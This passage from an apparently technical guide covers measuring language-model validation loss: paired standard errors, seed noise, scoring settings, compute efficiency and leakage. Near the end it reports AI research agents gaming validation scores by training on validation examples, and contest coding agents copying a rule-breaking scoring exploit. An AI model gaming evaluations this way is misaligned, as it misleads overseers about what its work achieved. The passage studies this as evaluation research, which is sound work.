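documents of equal length. A single book that supplies half the bytes reduces this to less than four, however many short documents supply the rest.

### Paired comparison

Most of the spread between documents comes from their difficulty, which affects every model. A developer who compares two models can remove it by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each document and calculating the standard error of the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error for 500 documents is 0.0009. Without pairing, it would be

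$$\sqrt{0.009^2 + 0.009^2} \approx 0.013,$$

and it would take 200 times as many documents to match the paired result.

Pairing helps more when the same documents are hard for both models. In this example, the models' scores have a correlation of 0.995, which is plausible for two variants of one recipe. If the correlation were 0.9, the differences would have a spread of 0.09 and a standard error of 0.004.

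*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions (data noise) and noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question (prediction noise). Loss on running text has practically no prediction noise, because the developer reads the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers.

To choose a size in advance, the developer can decide on the smallest difference $\delta$ that matters and estimate the spread $\sigma_d$ of the paired differences from a small pilot. The number of documents that gives an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level is

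$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

| Smallest difference, bits per byte | Similar models ($\sigma_d = 0.02$) | Dissimilar models ($\sigma_d = 0.09$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 90 documents | 1,800 documents |
| 0.003 | 350 documents | 7,100 documents |
| 0.001 | 3,100 documents | 63,500 documents |

### Variation between training runs

The paired standard error shows how reliably one trained model beats another, but not whether its training recipe is better, because training the same recipe again with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this variation seed noise and measures it as the standard deviation of the final scores of several runs. Because repeating a large run takes a lot of compute, the paper proposes estimating the noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run.

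Published measurements of seed noise vary widely:

| Source | Models | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) | 1.17 billion parameters, three seeds | Range of up to 0.0035 or 0.0085 in loss per token, depending on the method |
| Cagnasso and colleagues, cited in *SPICE* (2026) | 134 million parameters, four seeds | Standard deviation of up to 0.011 in loss per token |
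| *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) | 50 million parameters in the unchanged recipe, five minutes of training, three to five seeds | Standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte |

The last figure is large partly because the unchanged recipe had time for only 20 training steps. It could still be too low for general use, since the seeds changed the model's starting values but not the order of the data.

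If a developer trains each of two recipes with $k$ seeds, the standard error of the comparison is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k}}.$$

With a paired standard error of 0.0009 bits per byte and seed noise of 0.002, the difference between two recipes has a total standard error of 0.0030 when each is run once. Adding documents could reduce this only to 0.0028, while running each recipe four times would reduce it to 0.0017.

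Many researchers don't have the compute for the extra runs. *SPICE* uses one seed per configuration, uses the saved compute for tuning, and rounds losses to two decimal places. Rounding at least hides most differences that seed noise could explain. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) uses three seeds and reports the range of results, but warns that this is not a confidence interval.

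### Combining errors across domains

If domain $d$ has weight $w_d$ in the overall score and standard error $\mathrm{SE}_d$, and the domains share no related documents, the overall standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_d w_d^2\,\mathrm{SE}_d^2}.$$

If fourteen equally weighted domains each have a paired standard error of 0.0009, the overall standard error is 0.00024. If one of those domains instead consists of 20 book excerpts with a spread of 0.05 in the paired differences, its standard error is 0.011, and the overall standard error more than triples to 0.0008. Adding books would then reduce it far more than adding web pages. For a fixed total number of documents, the overall error is smallest when each domain's share is proportional to its weight times its spread.

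The formula covers only the noise from the choice of documents. It leaves out seed noise, which may not average out across domains because a lucky training run can be better in all of them. Testing each domain separately also produces false positives. If two models were equally good in all 546 of Paloma's domains, tests at the 5% level would still find a significant difference in about 27 of them.

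### Paloma's sample-size experiment

To choose Paloma's sample sizes, Magnusson and colleagues drew 20 random subsamples of C4's validation text at each of several sizes and scored them with checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. The standard deviation of perplexity fell as the samples grew and as the model trained longer. The average stayed fairly stable, with a slight downward trend at the smallest sizes. From these results they extrapolated their targets of 100,000 tokens per domain and 1 million per source.

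They call this a heuristic. It assumes that variation in C4 under one model resembles variation in other domains and under other models, although variation probably also depends on the length and variety of the documents and the strength of the model. Adopting better targets later would, like any change to the evaluation text, require decontaminating the training data again and retraining all six models.

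In a smaller test of precision, a checkpoint trained on 286 billion tokens had an average perplexity of 16.14 across four samples of 4 million tokens each, with a standard deviation of 0.11, or about 0.007 nats per token. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about 0.014 nats for 1 million tokens and 0.043 for 100,000. At 100,000 tokens, a single model's loss on one domain would have a 95% margin of about 3%. Four samples are too few for an exact figure, but this margin is clearly too wide for comparing scores measured on different samples. Two similar models scored on the same 100,000 tokens can be compared much more precisely, but the test did not measure the precision of such comparisons.

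### Scoring settings

Two people can score the same model on the same documents and get different results. The first reason is that they may give the model different amounts of context. Tan and colleagues compared the compression rates of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the second kilobyte of a scientific paper and on the last half of a 32-kilobyte excerpt. RWKV7, a recurrent model, was 0.067 percentage points better than Qwen3 on the earlier text and 0.367 points worse on the later text. Falcon-H1, which combines recurrence with attention, was 0.025 points worse than Qwen3 on the earlier text and 0.082 points better on the later text. Scoring only short excerpts would therefore rank the three models in the opposite order to scoring only the later parts of long papers.

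Documents longer than a model's context have to be split into windows. Separate windows take the least compute, but the first tokens of each later window have almost no context, whereas in use the model would have the preceding text. Overlapping windows avoid this by repeating some earlier text and scoring only the new part. With windows of 2,048 tokens that advance by 512, every token after the first window has at least 1,536 tokens of context, but scoring takes about four times the compute. Magnusson and colleagues use separate windows for efficiency. Either method works if every model is scored the same way, but results from the two aren't comparable.

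Some programs join many documents into one long input, because training code usually does so. The model can then use one document to predict the next. Magnusson and colleagues compared both formats on samples of 40 million tokens. Perplexity was 16.18 (standard deviation 0.03) for separate documents and 20.07 (standard deviation 3.25) for joined ones. They suspect that joining makes the cuts fall in different places each time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they reused the same four random selections at every size for separate documents but drew new ones at each size for joined documents. Scoring documents separately is still safer.

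Many models are trained with a special marker at the start of each document, and without it they have nothing from which to predict the first token. If omitting the marker adds 20 bits to a model's total loss on a 2,000-byte document, the score rises by 0.01 bits per byte, which is more than many differences between models. The developer should give each model the marker it had in training, leave the marker's own probability out of the score, and treat the end marker the same way for every model.

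A limit set in tokens can give each model different text. If every document stops after 3,584 tokens, a tokenizer with longer tokens covers more of the document, including later passages that are easier to predict. Tan and colleagues avoid this by applying their limit under all eight tokenizers, so every model gets the same text. A model with a ninth tokenizer might need more tokens for that text, so the developer has to check that the text still fits within the limit.

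Unicode allows more than one encoding of some characters. An "é" can be a single character of two bytes, or an "e" followed by a separate accent, which together take three bytes. Tan and colleagues use a standard form called NFC, which has the single character. Some tokenizers also change the text, for example by altering spaces. To find such changes, the developer can turn each model's tokens back into text and compare the result with the original byte by byte.

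Even bits per byte doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. A model could produce "raining" from several sequences of tokens, but the score counts only the probability of the sequence its tokenizer produces. Magnusson and colleagues cite measurements showing that this typically changes the result by less than 0.5%, so a difference of 0.3% between models with different tokenizers could come from this effect.

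A model can also keep learning during the evaluation. One valid entry in OpenAI's contest scored a chunk of a document, trained briefly on that chunk, and then scored the next, starting afresh with each new document. The model never trained on text before predicting it, so this isn't leakage. But its score measures the model together with the learning procedure, so it isn't comparable with the score of a fixed model.

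### Compute efficiency

A difference of 0.005 bits per byte means little to someone deciding whether to change a training recipe. Reflection therefore converts losses into computation. For each validation dataset, it fits a curve to the losses of the unchanged recipe at several model sizes,

$$L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^{b} + c,$$

where $C$ is the training computation, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. If a changed recipe reaches loss $L$ with computation $C$, its compute efficiency is the computation that the unchanged recipe would need for that loss, divided by $C$:

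$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

A value of 1.2 means that the unchanged recipe would need 20% more computation.

The exponent $1/b$ magnifies small errors. If $b$ is −0.1, and some fault in the validation set lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 1%, the compute efficiency is multiplied by

$$0.99^{-10} = 1.106.$$

The change appears to be worth 10.6% more computation, although it had no effect. An exponent of −0.1 is realistic. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports −0.084 for the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation. With that exponent, the same 1% error would look like a gain of 12.7%.

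The floor is much harder to estimate. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* fits two formulas to one collection of training runs and gets floors of 1.42 and 1.03. The second formula better predicted the losses of a larger model. The formulas also have different exponents, which largely offset the difference in floors, so near a loss of 2.30, a fall of 0.01 converts to a gain of about 9% under the first formula and 10% under the second. The conversion is therefore more reliable than the floor, at least close to the losses used for the fit.

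Reflection found that compute efficiency had to change by more than 5% for the change to be statistically significant, given seed noise and sampling noise. With an exponent of −0.1, that is a change of about 0.5% in the loss above the floor. The threshold depends on the models and validation sets. *Repetition Mismatch* found that loss varied between seeds by up to 0.0085, which would look like a compute-efficiency gain of about 8% under the second formula at a loss of 2.30. Other developers can find their own threshold by training the unchanged recipe several times and calculating how much its compute efficiency appears to vary. Testing each change at several model sizes reduces the risk of being misled by one lucky run, although Reflection found little useful signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters.

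### When leakage cancels out

Leakage matters to a comparison only if it helps one model more than the other. If it lowers the scores of models A and B by $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the measured difference is

$$S_A - S_B = (\text{true difference}) - (\lambda_A - \lambda_B).$$

Suppose 5% of the validation bytes are in the training data, and the leak lowers the score on those bytes by 0.10 bits per byte. The overall score then falls by 0.005 bits per byte. If a developer compares two models of the same size, trained on the same data in the same order, that differ only in a detail such as the activation function, both scores fall by about that much and the error nearly cancels out.

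The effect of the leaked text no longer cancels if the developer changes the training data. If the new mixture leaves out the source with the leaked text, the old mixture appears better by 0.005. With a paired standard error of 0.0009, this false result would look highly significant, and collecting more documents of the same kind would make it look more certain.

Some changes to the training recipe alter the effect of a leak even when the documents stay the same. A larger model memorises more, a second pass through the data doubles the number of times the model sees the leaked text, and a new data order can move that text closer to the end of training. In those cases the developer should remove the overlap before comparing the models.

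### Overfitting by repeated use

Each time developers choose a model by its validation score, they favour models that happen to do well on those documents. Suppose 50 variants are equally good, and the choice of documents shifts each one's score independently with a standard error of 0.0009 bits per byte. The best will look about 0.002 bits per byte better than the average. For 2,000 variants, roughly the number of submissions in OpenAI's contest, the gap is about 0.003.

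Seed noise creates a related problem. A lucky training run may produce a model that really does predict new text better, even though its recipe is no better than the others. Testing on a second set of documents reveals luck in the choice of documents, but this model's advantage can remain. Detecting a lucky seed requires training the recipe again with a different seed, after which the advantage will probably disappear.

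Reusing a test set seems to do less harm in practice than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes earlier studies of image benchmarks and of more than a hundred machine learning competitions, in which most gains on a heavily used test set carried over to new data. It also cites a large reanalysis of automatic tuning in which overfitting was common and usually mild, but sometimes led the tuning to select a configuration worse than the default.

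In their own experiment, AI research agents worked on eight tasks, including training a language model on 100 million tokens of WikiText-103. The agents made up to several hundred attempts per task and saw only their validation scores, while the researchers kept a separate set to check the results. Scores on the two sets stayed close on all eight tasks. New agents that received only a 32-token description of a recipe, without access to the validation set, came within 5% of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. This suggests the gains came from general choices, such as batch size, and not from quirks of the validation data.

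The agents did overfit when they could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the separate set, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. When Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, the agents did as well as before or slightly better. Developers who let agents run their experiments could therefore keep the validation text out of reach and return only as much detail as the work needs. But thresholds of 5% and 10% are far too coarse to rule out the 0.3% advantage in the example above.

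The remedy is a final test set, built the same way as the validation set, split from it by group and used once. If the result is disappointing and the developer goes back to tuning, the test set has become a second validation set and needs to be replaced. The test set also has to be as large as the validation set to confirm equally small differences. The private reserve that guards against leaks can't also serve as the final test set, because its first use exposes it.

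*Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of automated research agents, uses a different final check. Its agents minimise validation loss on one web corpus, OpenWebText, and the researchers then measure perplexity on LAMBADA and part of C4, which contain other kinds of text. A real improvement in ability should carry over to these, but a gain that doesn't might still be real and limited to the first corpus. This check therefore complements rather than replaces a test set from the original sources.

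Frequent use also gives people more chances to exploit the scoring program. OpenAI reports that when an entry outside the contest's rules scored unusually well, other participants' coding agents sometimes copied the idea. The organisers built an AI tool to flag suspicious entries for human review. A fresh test set would not catch a fault in the scoring program, so someone has to read the code behind any surprisingly good result.

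### What to publish

Readers need enough information to judge whether a difference in scores could come from the data or the scoring. The owner of a private set can publish nearly all of this information without releasing the text. The table gives sample entries for an imaginary domain of court rulings.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Sources and dates | Rulings published from March to June 2026, collected from two court websites on 8 July |
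| Counts at each step | 2,400 collected; 310 dropped as damaged, 95 as possibly machine-written, 640 as duplicates and 55 for overlap with training data; 500 drawn at random from the remaining 1,300 |
| Detector | Name, version, threshold, and false positives among 300 older rulings from the same courts |
| Overlap | Matching method and threshold, with the share of rulings that matched each model's training data, or "not checked" where the data is closed |
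| Scoring | Software version, context length, window overlap, start marker, truncation and Unicode form |
| Results | Bits per byte, number of rulings and of independent groups, standard error, and number of training seeds |
| Version | Version number, hash of the file and a list of changes |
| Known gaps | No family courts, because they don't publish their rulings |

Miller recommends publishing the paired difference between two models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. Readers can't reconstruct these from averages alone. If the owner also releases each document's score and length under an anonymous number, other people can calculate the differences themselves and try different domain weights.

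The scoring entry can be short. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* names the evaluation program and its version, and states that it uses a maximum context of 1,024 tokens and adds no start marker. The entry for the validation set's version matters because removing even a few faulty documents changes every model's score. The owner should keep the old file, give the corrected one a new version number, and rescore all the models on it before comparing them.
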